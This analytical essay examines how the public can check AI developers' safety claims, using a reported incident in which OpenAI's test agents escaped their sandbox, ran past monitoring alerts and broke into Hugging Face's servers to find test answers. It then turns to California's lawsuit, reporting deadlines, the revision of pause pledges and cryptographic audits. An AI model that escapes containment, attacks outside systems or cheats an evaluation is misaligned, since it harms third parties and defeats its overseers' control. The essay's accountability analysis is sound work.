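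Both failed. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to the test. The Decoder reports that they took roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company detected an autonomous AI intruder, removed it and reported the attack to law enforcement. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI knew yet whose model was responsible. According to OpenAI's later technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert notified OpenAI that agents were misbehaving inside its own network. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and the two companies realised that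 they were probably investigating the same incident.

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment" and that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The second phrase is accurate about the alert of 19 July. But OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only by comparing evidence with the victim, a week after the attack had ended. Many readers would have credited OpenAI's monitoring with more than it achieved.

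The technical report also disclosed warnings that the first statement had not mentioned:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and noticed forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to the hacking test, and the responders on call advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after another alert, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. They shut that system down and added protections.
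- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.
- On 8 July, agents reached the public internet.

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It adds that the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood the significance of the messages between agents.

OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. The June failure came after the alert, when people saw it, understood where the activity came from and let the test continue. A claim such as "We monitor our models" should therefore state who must respond to an alert, how quickly, and whether that person can stop the test. Whether safeguards keep working is a separate question. The protections OpenAI added on 5 and 6 July did not contain the agents on 8 July. OpenAI now writes that establishing a security guarantee once is not enough, and it plans to have its own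 models regularly attack its research systems to check that the controls still work.

For several weeks, outsiders had little information beyond what the two companies chose to publish. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions because the investigation was ongoing. California's law on the most capable AI models didn't require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

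The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, published on 26 August, covers the agents' behaviour from 26 June to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and OpenAI's discovery of the attack, for which the public still relies mainly on OpenAI's account.

### California's complaint, statement by statement

On 16 November, California sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. At least eight other states were already suing over harm to ChatGPT's users, but this case concerns what happens inside the company. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. It breaks "we have strong safeguards" into several distinct assurances that it attributes to the company, and disputes each with a factual allegation. The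 table's last row comes from Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted report on the complaint. The middle column contains allegations that no court has ruled on.

| Assurance attributed to OpenAI | What California alleges | What OpenAI has said about the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate safeguards apply throughout development (coverage) | OpenAI deliberately omits or removes the protections on its public models when it trains and tests models | It switched off those safeguards in this test to measure the models' full ability |
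| Secure test environments keep models from doing real damage (effectiveness) | The environment was flawed, agents escaped from it, and OpenAI has lost control of agents over 80 times in testing | Agents did escape, with the help of a software flaw that was previously unknown |
| Tests run under strict control and constant oversight (continuity) | In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | Some early signals could have triggered an earlier response |
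| OpenAI monitors its models robustly (effectiveness) | By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later | Its own tools raised an alert on 19 July, and it made the connection on 20 July |
| The Preparedness Framework calls for continuous, robust monitoring (adherence) | OpenAI failed to implement that monitoring | It is now establishing a consistent baseline for monitoring its research systems |

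OpenAI's publications support much of the middle column, at least for the July test. OpenAI and California disagree more about what the assurances meant and whether OpenAI should have expected the attack. OpenAI describes a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including test tasks that may have been impossible to solve. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and the warnings from May onwards support its view. The unknown software flaw is a weaker defence for OpenAI than for most hacking victims, because the test measured whether the models could find and exploit flaws, and a company running such a test should plan for the models to succeed.

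OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that California seemed to be targeting one company for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). He also told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that the company had since published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

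The first point has some support. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought with three other groups against five AI companies, alleges that an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government health database and that an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. But even if other companies have the same problem, that doesn't make OpenAI's earlier assurances accurate. The improvements Pusateri lists came after the incident, so they are evidence about OpenAI's current safeguards, not the ones it had in July.

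California says that OpenAI gave the figure of "over 80" to the Attorney General's office, so the state probably did not exaggerate it. But the figure means little without a definition of losing control. It could include anything from an agent that opened a forbidden web page to the attack on Hugging Face. It also has no denominator. OpenAI says it has reviewed millions of runs from training and testing, so the rate may be tiny, but a single event was enough to harm Hugging Face.

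California's lawyers have struggled to learn more. They allege that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the office. If the allegation is true, even a state that can legally demand records couldn't readily check a claim about internal safeguards.

### Public safeguards and internal tests

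In its technical report, OpenAI defends the safeguards on its public products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that the instructions and software surrounding its public models could make them over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. Its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

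These results concern effectiveness, and OpenAI produced them itself. "Over 100 times" is also relative and could mean a fall from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint says about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly, about seven would still have attacked. The number might have been lower, because the agents encouraged and helped one another, but the reduction OpenAI reported doesn't show that the public safeguards would have prevented the attack.

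More importantly, those safeguards were off in the models being tested. Someone who read that OpenAI's models had strong protections against hacking could easily have assumed that models under test had them too. The claim may have been true of ChatGPT, and any customer could have gathered evidence for it by sending prompts, but those prompts would not have revealed that the company ran more capable models without the protections. Outsiders learned this because an attack reached a company that could detect it.

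California also alleges that OpenAI made assurances about the tests themselves, including that they ran under constant oversight. If so, the public believed a false claim about testing rather than misapplying a claim about ChatGPT. The court will need the exact wording and date of each statement to tell which happened.

The state uses umbrella language too. According to Barmann, Attorney General Rob Bonta told reporters that the law forbids building or testing things that can hurt people "without proper safeguards". California wants a court order that changes OpenAI's practices, and "proper safeguards" would be too vague for such an order. OpenAI would need to know which tests the order covered and what it required in each.

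For a developer that tests hacking agents, a more checkable set of commitments might read like this:

- Coverage: these rules apply to every test in 2027 in which we switch off a model's hacking safeguards.
- Effectiveness: an outside team tries to get out of the test environment every month, and we publish the number of attempts and successes.
- Continuity: a named person on duty can stop any test, and must do so within 15 minutes of an alert that an agent may have escaped.
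- Adherence: we record every exception to these rules and show the records to an auditor.
- Disclosure: if an agent enters someone else's system without permission, we tell the owner within 24 hours of finding out.

The public could check that the monthly figures are published, but only an auditor could check that they are right. An owner who detects an intrusion could partly check the promise to tell owners, because the owner has some of the evidence. Hugging Face, for example, could have compared its own logs with the date of OpenAI's call. But a 24-hour deadline that starts when the developer finds out gives owners little protection if the developer's monitoring is poor. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials, so it would probably have met that deadline even though the break-in had ended a week earlier.

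In August, OpenAI called for a law requiring developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation and to strengthen security throughout development, according to Fortune (2026). Such a law would require every developer to monitor its internal tests. It would still need to define an adequate response to an alert, because a rule that required only monitoring could have been satisfied on 27 June.

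## Claims about remedies and about stopping

"We act quickly when something goes wrong" is another umbrella claim. It can cover reporting incidents, fixing flaws, answering users, withdrawing a model, compensating people and pausing development. Outsiders can often see how a company responded in a case they know about, but they can't see the cases it never disclosed.

| Promise | What an outsider can observe | What stays hidden |
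|---|---|---|
| Report incidents | A published report and its date | Incidents the company missed or kept quiet |
| Fix reported flaws | Whether the reported example still works | Whether the fix removed the cause |
| Answer users | Whether a channel exists, and how long one reply took | The share of all reports that staff answered |
| Withdraw a model | Whether customers can still use it | Whether staff still use it |
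| Compensate the harmed | A court judgment, or a payment the recipient talks about | Confidential settlements and rejected claims |
| Pause development | An announcement | Whether training stopped |

A promise to give users a way to report problems is the easiest to check. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2023) promised clearly marked ways for users to report harmful outputs. A tester with an ordinary account could look for the report button, send some reports and time the replies. The tester could also report a way around the safeguards and try it again a month later, first in the same words and then in different ones, because the company may have blocked only the original wording.

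Outsiders can check only part of a promise to withdraw a model. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised stronger restrictions if it couldn't make a dangerous model safe enough by other means. It would take the model out of service if the safeguards against misuse fell short, and delete the weights if security was inadequate. Customers would notice at once if the model was taken out of service, but they couldn't tell whether Anthropic had deleted every copy of the weights.

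Safety commitments can easily leave out compensation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, contains no promise to pay anyone who is harmed. A checkable promise would specify who qualifies, how much the company pays and by when.

### Deadlines for reporting incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains a remedy precise enough that violations can be identified. Developers of the most capable models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. According to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site, the report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

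The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets comparable deadlines, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The Code is voluntary, but providers of models with systemic risk can follow it to show that they meet their binding duties under the EU AI Act. Providers that don't sign it must show equivalent compliance in another way. New York's RAISE Act also sets a deadline.

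| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act | Safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

A company that reports an ordinary critical incident on day 16 has broken California's rule, however it interprets "promptly". SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's Public Records Act, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley, so the public has no right to see them and may never learn of the violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that officials may share a report with the legislature, the governor or the federal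 government.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. In Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, which may be why SB 53 didn't oblige OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face's servers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also includes cases where a model deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. That sounds closer to what the agents did, so whether the law covers such an attack depends largely on how narrowly it defines evasion. The EU Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit the attack better.

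Unreported incidents are the hardest part to check, but SB 53 lets officials estimate their number because members of the public can file reports too. Suppose developers report 20 incidents, the public reports 10, and 4 appear on both lists (these numbers are invented). Developers have then reported 4 of the 10 incidents the public reported, or 40%. If they report 40% of all incidents, the total is 20 / 0.4 = 50. The two lists contain 26 different incidents, so about 24 are on neither. The true number is probably higher, since developers are likely to report a smaller share of the incidents that nobody outside could have noticed.

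### Promises that begin with "if"

Many remedies are conditional commitments of the form "if X, we will do Y". The main documents of this kind are frontier safety policies, which Zhang and colleagues describe as frameworks in which developers commit to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability. A company breaks such a promise only if X happens and it doesn't do Y. Until X happens, no one can tell from the company's record whether it would keep the promise.

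Rehearsals provide some evidence in the meantime. Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy to run exercises for several scenarios, including a pause in training. An auditor could confirm that the exercises took place, though a rehearsed pause costs the company far less than a real one.

The company usually decides whether X has happened, and it also bears the cost of Y. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company with the teenagers' assistant would have a similar conflict over its promise to switch off a feature while it investigates a serious injury, since its own staff would decide which injuries are serious. A trigger that outsiders can observe, such as a teenager's hospital stay, would leave the staff less discretion.

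Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a recent example of a condition that a company says it has met. The 2026 policy gives two ways to meet it. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, relative to both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. For the second, it must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

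"Double" here means two years of normal progress in one year. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, which multiplies effective scale by 3 × 3 = 9. At double speed, a year's progress would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it can "observe or expect" this rate.

On 10 November, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) as it prepared to go public. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) quotes a passage in which the company says it has met the threshold because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it has observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold. Zinner points out that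 both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

It makes sense to count expectations because faster progress shows up in test scores only after the research behind it has happened, so a company that waits for the scores may act too late. But expectations are harder to check than acceleration that has already occurred. METR could examine past acceleration because Anthropic gave it internal data, but readers of the filing don't have the forecasts behind the decision. According to Zinner, Anthropic doesn't specify in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. A statement such as "We expect to reach double speed by 30 June 2027, with a probability of 70%" would at least let outsiders compare the forecast with what happened.

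It is also unclear what Anthropic must now do. Its plans at this threshold include ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour, but not an automatic pause. It must get an outside review of any risk report that leaves out important information and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one it concludes has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic has met the threshold only because of what it expects to happen, it could argue that no such model exists yet and that this duty hasn't begun. Zinner reports that the company is still "evaluating the implications".

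### How the pause pledges changed

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its submission to the British government, Anthropic called its commitment to pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its policy. The wording has since changed considerably.

| Version | When Anthropic would pause or delay | How competitors affect the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Its ability to build stronger models outstrips its ability to follow the matching safety procedures | Dangerous models elsewhere don't make Anthropic's acceptable |
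| May 2025 | A model in training is at least as capable as one that needs stronger security, and that security isn't ready | Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor crosses a threshold without equivalent protection |
| July 2026 | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and its case for safety falls short, but only in two situations | Anthropic must have a clear lead, or every competitor with such a model must have strong safety measures |

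A single competitor without strong safety measures can release Anthropic from its 2026 pledge. If that competitor is about to build a highly capable model, Anthropic has no clear lead, and not every competitor at that stage has strong safety measures. Anthropic adds that it often won't have enough information to know whether it has a clear lead or whether all such competitors have strong safety measures. In other cases it "would strongly consider pausing", a promise it could keep by discussing a pause and deciding against it.

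Anthropic dropped the earlier pledge in version 3.0, in February 2026, citing a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying more bluntly that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor adds that Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed similar concerns. Anthropic still supports stopping together, and in June it called on AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their successors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*.

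Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The phrase "weakened or eliminated" combines two claims that need to be checked separately. Meta, for example, could have added an exception to its promise or deleted it, and only a comparison of each company's dated texts can show which happened.

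Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change in a personal capacity, responds that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The 2025 policy does contain such a warning in a footnote. In 2023, however, the policy rejected a similar argument in a footnote about assigning safety levels, because it could lead to a "race to the bottom".

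The timing supports the critics. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its newest model had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It replaced the policy two weeks later and announced in November that it had met the new threshold for automated research. The 2025 policy had a similar upper threshold, for "dramatic acceleration" in AI development, and required at least enough security to stop states from stealing the weights. The 2026 policy recommends roughly that level of security to the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't commit to reaching it alone.

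None of this shows that Anthropic broke the old pledge, because while the pledge was in force, it hadn't concluded that a model had crossed either research threshold. But people who relied on the pledge lost it shortly before it might have mattered, so it is reasonable to call this moving the goalposts. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concludes that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, though it raises the concern that others will use the change as an excuse. That is a fair defence of announcing the change, but it also suggests that Anthropic had pledged more than it was prepared to do.

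### What would make a revision checkable

Anthropic's record of changes shows how useful such a record can be. In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had completed a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It also extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed work. Readers can judge that explanation because they have the old deadline, the length of the delay and the new deadline.

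Anthropic's policy page offers marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for version 3.0, the largest change. The changelog describes that version only as "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the reasons. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be nearly unreadable, so a table labelling each old commitment as kept, weakened, replaced or dropped would work better.

Anthropic has also weakened its commitment to give notice. In 2025 it promised to publish a new version of its policy before any changes took effect. The 2026 policy allows publication "prior to or on" the effective date, so the notice period can be zero. SB 53 requires developers to publish changes to their safety frameworks within 30 days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The public will therefore learn about changes, but perhaps too late to object to them.

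A developer that wanted people to rely on a conditional commitment could add these rules about changing it:

- We keep every version online, with its dates.
- We publish any weaker version 60 days before it takes effect, and list each promise that it weakens or drops.
- We state how close we are to each affected threshold, and give an auditor the evidence.
- The old version continues to apply to any model whose training began before the announcement.

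The last rule matters most for a pause pledge, because without it a company could drop the pledge when a model in training approaches the threshold. The rule would still allow the company to change its mind about future models. An outsider could check the archive and the 60 days, but would need an auditor to confirm when training began.

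## Cryptographic and hardware proofs of confidential facts

Many of the components so far need an auditor only because the evidence is confidential. A parent can't check which model answered her son, for example, because the company won't publish the model's weights. But a company can prove a narrow fact about a secret file without showing the file to anyone. The main tools are cryptographic commitments, zero-knowledge proofs and secure enclaves.

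A company can make a cryptographic commitment to a file by publishing its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so the company can't later show an auditor a different file. The contents of a short file might be easy to guess, and anyone could check a guess by hashing it, so the company adds a long random number to the file before hashing. A dated hash proves that the file existed by that date, but not that it didn't exist earlier, so it wouldn't expose a company that claimed to have started training a model later than it did.

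A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about a sealed file is true and reveals nothing else about the file. Checking such a proof can take much less work than repeating the calculation. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a company claims that A × B = C, where each table has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. Multiplying them the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers, r, and test whether

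A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes only 75 million multiplications. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p, or about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime. In a full proof, the company commits to the intermediate numbers, answers similar random checks, and masks its answers so that they don't reveal the weights.

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer with encrypted memory, designed so that even the machine's owner can't read the data or alter the program. Remote attestation lets a distant user check what software the enclave is running. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the hardware. The user checks the signature, compares the hash with that of a published program, and only then sends any data.

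### From an audit to a reply

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combine fingerprints and enclaves in a procedure that connects an audit to a single reply. For the teenagers' assistant and its 300 crisis conversations, it would work like this:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and prompts.
2. The auditor sends these to a new enclave in encrypted form, and the company sends its model the same way. Neither can see what the other sent.
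3. The enclave runs the test. It signs a record containing the score and the fingerprints of the model, code and prompts, and publishes the record in a public log.
4. Months later, a teenager opens the assistant. Another enclave loads the company's model, compares its fingerprint with the log, and stops if they differ.
5. The teenager sends an encrypted prompt. The reply comes with a signed record that links the model, its audit score, the prompt and the reply, and the teenager's app checks this record against the log.

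| Stage | What it proves | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting the model | The company can't present another file as the audited one | Nobody can find two files with the same hash |
| Running the test | This model got this score on this test | The chip is secure, its maker is honest, and the code grades replies correctly |
| Publishing the record | Everyone can see the same score | Nobody can alter or remove old entries in the log |
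| Answering the user | This reply came from the audited model | The second enclave is secure, and the user's app checks the record |

The assumption about the chip is serious because the company may own the machine. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that NVIDIA lists "Sophisticated Physical attacks" among the attacks its H100 enclaves are not meant to stop. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on hardware from several makers so that people can choose which signature to trust, but a single broken enclave could then leak the model or the test.

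The prototype also needed a compressed copy of Llama-3.1-8B to fit in the enclave's memory. A signed record can prove that the copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. The company may still deploy the full model and treat the audit of the copy as a valid approximation. In tests, the compressed model scored 51.4% on a general knowledge exam and the uncompressed one 58.9%, though the two runs also differed in how much text the model could process at once. On a safety test, the toxic reply rates were close, at 2.4% and 2.6%.

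Attestation also does not reduce sampling error. The 2.4% comes from 500 prompts, so the true rate on similar prompts could plausibly be between 1.4% and 4.1%.

### What the proofs cost

Running a model in an enclave on recent hardware slows it only slightly if the system is well configured. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same machine with and without the protection and found that it reduced output by about 1–3% on a well-configured system and by 30–40% on one with stock software. Both researchers work for a vendor, Confidential.ai.

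The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with $0.12 on a graphics chip without an enclave. Most of that 48-fold difference came from running the model on ordinary processors, and the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost.

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker, but it takes much more computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured the overhead of zkLLM, a system from 2024, at 249 to 341 times the plain computation on a model with 7 billion parameters. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles a model more than 50 times as large. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026),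 also from November, reported 41 to 50 times for a system that covers whole replies but isn't zero-knowledge.

| System | Model size | Measured cost | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 249–341 times plain computation | Proves an approximate version of the model |
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | 70–95 times; about 111 tokens a second on one H100 chip | By default, checks one token per proof; doesn't check random sampling |
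| Sable | 32 billion | 41–50 times; 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | About 20,000 proofs would reveal secret weights |

The multiples are only roughly comparable because they use different baselines and machines. For example, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM at 388 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model, while *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* recorded 34 to 48 seconds.

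FlashProve and Sable both produce proofs about an integer version of the model, because the rounding in ordinary computer arithmetic can vary from run to run. Sable's version of the 32-billion-parameter model agrees with the original on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions, according to Solberg. The auditor therefore has to test the integer version and the company has to serve it, or the proof and the audit score will describe different models.

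A company could reduce the cost by proving only a sample of replies. If it proved one in 1,000 at 70 times the normal cost, its computing bill would rise by about 7%. If it secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of replies, a random check of 1,000 replies would miss this about 4 times in 100,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). But someone other than the company would have to choose which replies to check, and only after the company had sent them.

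*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead samples parts of the computation behind each reply, which lets the company run its ordinary model unchanged. If a share s of the computation is bad, k random checks all miss it with probability (1 − s)ᵏ. With the default settings of s = 0.5 and k = 105, that is 2⁻¹⁰⁵, so even a company that tried 2⁶⁴ times would have a negligible chance of passing. But a company could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. Lowering the limit on s to 10% would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much work.

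An auditor who is allowed to see the weights can use a simpler method and run the model again. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that modern software reproduces its results exactly if the auditor knows certain details of the original run. A mismatch then shows that the company's account was wrong. A parent has neither the weights nor the hardware to do this.

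Few companies seem to offer auditors any of this yet. In August, noze described the log as the level of proof available in production, and noted that Amazon's Bedrock service does not log model use by default.

### Training data and training runs

Proving how a company trained a model is harder than proving which model answered a query. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that nobody can verify a trained model by repeating the training and comparing fingerprints, because training has no single correct result. A checker needs evidence about the training process instead.

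Early systems tried to prove every training step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) reports that ZkAudit (2024) took 328 seconds per step for a model with 3.5 million parameters, and Kaizen (2024) took 882 seconds per step for one with 10.1 million. At that rate, Kaizen would take 2.8 years to prove a run of 100,000 steps for a model about 40,000 times smaller than the one FlashProve handles.

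Newer methods need less computation because they prove less. Liang and colleagues leave out the training run. The company commits to a finished model, the auditor then chooses test texts, and the company proves the model's score on them. Because the company commits first, it can't adjust the model to suit the texts. Proofs take an estimated 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, but these figures are sums of timings for separate operations, not measurements of complete proofs. The method provides no evidence about where the training data came from.

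*ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to a dataset that an authority has signed, without proving each training step. In *OVIG* (2026), a company commits to evidence from its whole training run, and a committee then examines randomly chosen intervals. This method assumes that most of the committee is honest, and it doesn't keep the data private in a dispute. These spot checks also work much better against widespread cheating than against a rare violation. If a company used teenagers' chats in only one of 1,000 intervals, a committee that examined 50 would have a 5% chance of picking that interval.

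A company can use a commitment to answer the narrower question of whether its data includes a particular document, and this takes little computation. The company arranges the fingerprints of its documents in a tree, where each branching point is a hash of the two items below it, and publishes only the top hash. It can then prove that a document is among 100 million others by revealing 27 hashes. If it has also proved that the documents are in sorted order, it can prove that one is absent by showing the two adjacent entries it would fall between. Publishers could use this to ask whether a particular article was in the training set. But changing one comma in an article changes its fingerprint, so the method would detect only exact copies.

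Even a perfect proof depends on accurate records. To prove that "The training set contains no conversations from under-18 accounts", a company would have to cryptographically commit to the dataset and prove that every account in it has an adult birth date. It would also have to prove that it used only this dataset to train the model it sells. False birth dates would undermine the proof, just as they would mislead an auditor who matched chats to accounts.

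### When the provable claim is the wrong one

In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo argue that technical verification can lead to misplaced trust. Making a governance problem computable requires replacing it with a mathematical statement, and they argue that this step relies on assumptions the field shares but has not examined. They find "systematic fallacies" in existing approaches and warn that dishonest developers can exploit the resulting loopholes.

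The systems described above make several assumptions that a dishonest company could use:

- The sealed file is the whole product. A fingerprint of the weights doesn't cover the age filter or the hidden instructions that make the assistant suitable for teenagers. The company could switch off the filter, and every reply would still carry a valid proof. Song includes hidden prompts in the commitment, and a company could add its filters, but someone has to notice that they belong there.
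- The score measures safety. A model can earn a genuine, signed, perfect score on a test that is too easy. In the procedure by Schnabl and colleagues, the company doesn't choose the test, which helps only if the auditor and regulator choose well.
- Cheating is large. Song defends the 50% limit on the grounds that companies usually save money in coarse ways, such as by using a cheaper model for a whole reply. A company that wanted to change what its assistant tells teenagers about one subject could alter a few words and stay far below the limit.
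- The company proves what matters. Proofs of five flattering facts wouldn't reveal that it had left out a sixth.

The best reply is that a narrow proof still rules out particular lies, and that most of these assumptions are just as risky without one. A parent who would otherwise have to trust the company about the test, the filter and the model can use a proof to check which model replied. Researchers often state the limits themselves. Liang and colleagues write that people should not read their certificate as a "broader guarantee about a model's safety", and Song lists several forms of cheating that the system doesn't prevent and estimates how much some of them could save.

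That reply is a better defense of the proofs than of the way companies might advertise them. Few parents will read the technical papers, and the words "cryptographically verified" on a product page would suggest far more than a fingerprint match. The remedy is for the company to print, next to that claim, the exact statement it proved. Paris, Moon and Guo want the field to develop rigorous technical and non-technical methods together, and they don't propose giving up on verification either.

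These proofs work best for components about a file's identity or origin, or about whether a computer ran a particular program. They work badly for events outside the computer and for questions of judgement.

| Component | Can the company prove it this way? | What remains to be judged or trusted |
|---|---|---|
| This reply came from the model the auditor tested | Yes | Whether the fingerprint also covers filters and instructions |
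| The model gave no dangerous replies in 300 test conversations | Yes, if software grades the replies | Whether the software recognises a dangerous reply |
| The training set contains no conversations from under-18 accounts | In principle, but full proofs of training are far too slow for large models | Whether the birth dates are true |
| The company deletes a teenager's conversations within 30 days of a request | No | Whether another copy exists |
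| A staff member answers a parent's report within two working days | Only that a reply existed by a certain date | Whether a person wrote it, and whether it helped |
| The test conversations cover the dangers teenagers actually face | No | Which dangers matter, and how teenagers talk about them |

For the last component, clinicians could sign the test before the enclave runs it. The log would then prove that they had approved the prompts, but a parent would still need another reason to think they had chosen the right ones.

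## How auditors handle bundled claims

Cryptographic proof can't show that a complaints desk is staffed, so someone has to read its records. Accountants have done this kind of work for decades, and under their standards they can't give an opinion on an umbrella claim. In a SOC 2 examination, the usual American check on companies that handle other firms' data, management first signs a written assertion about its systems. The auditor then tests the assertion against criteria fixed in advance and gives an opinion only on what management asserted.

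ISAE 3000, an international standard, applies the same logic to almost anything other than past financial results. If the company with the teenagers' assistant hired an accountant to examine its complaints desk, the work might go like this:

1. Management asserts that from 1 January to 30 June 2027, a staff member answered at least 95% of parents' reports of harm within two working days.
2. The company and the auditor settle the criteria, including whether an automatic acknowledgement counts as an answer.
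3. The auditor compares the company's list of reports with its inbox to see whether any are missing, then draws a random sample and reads the replies.
4. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the assertion is correct in all material respects.

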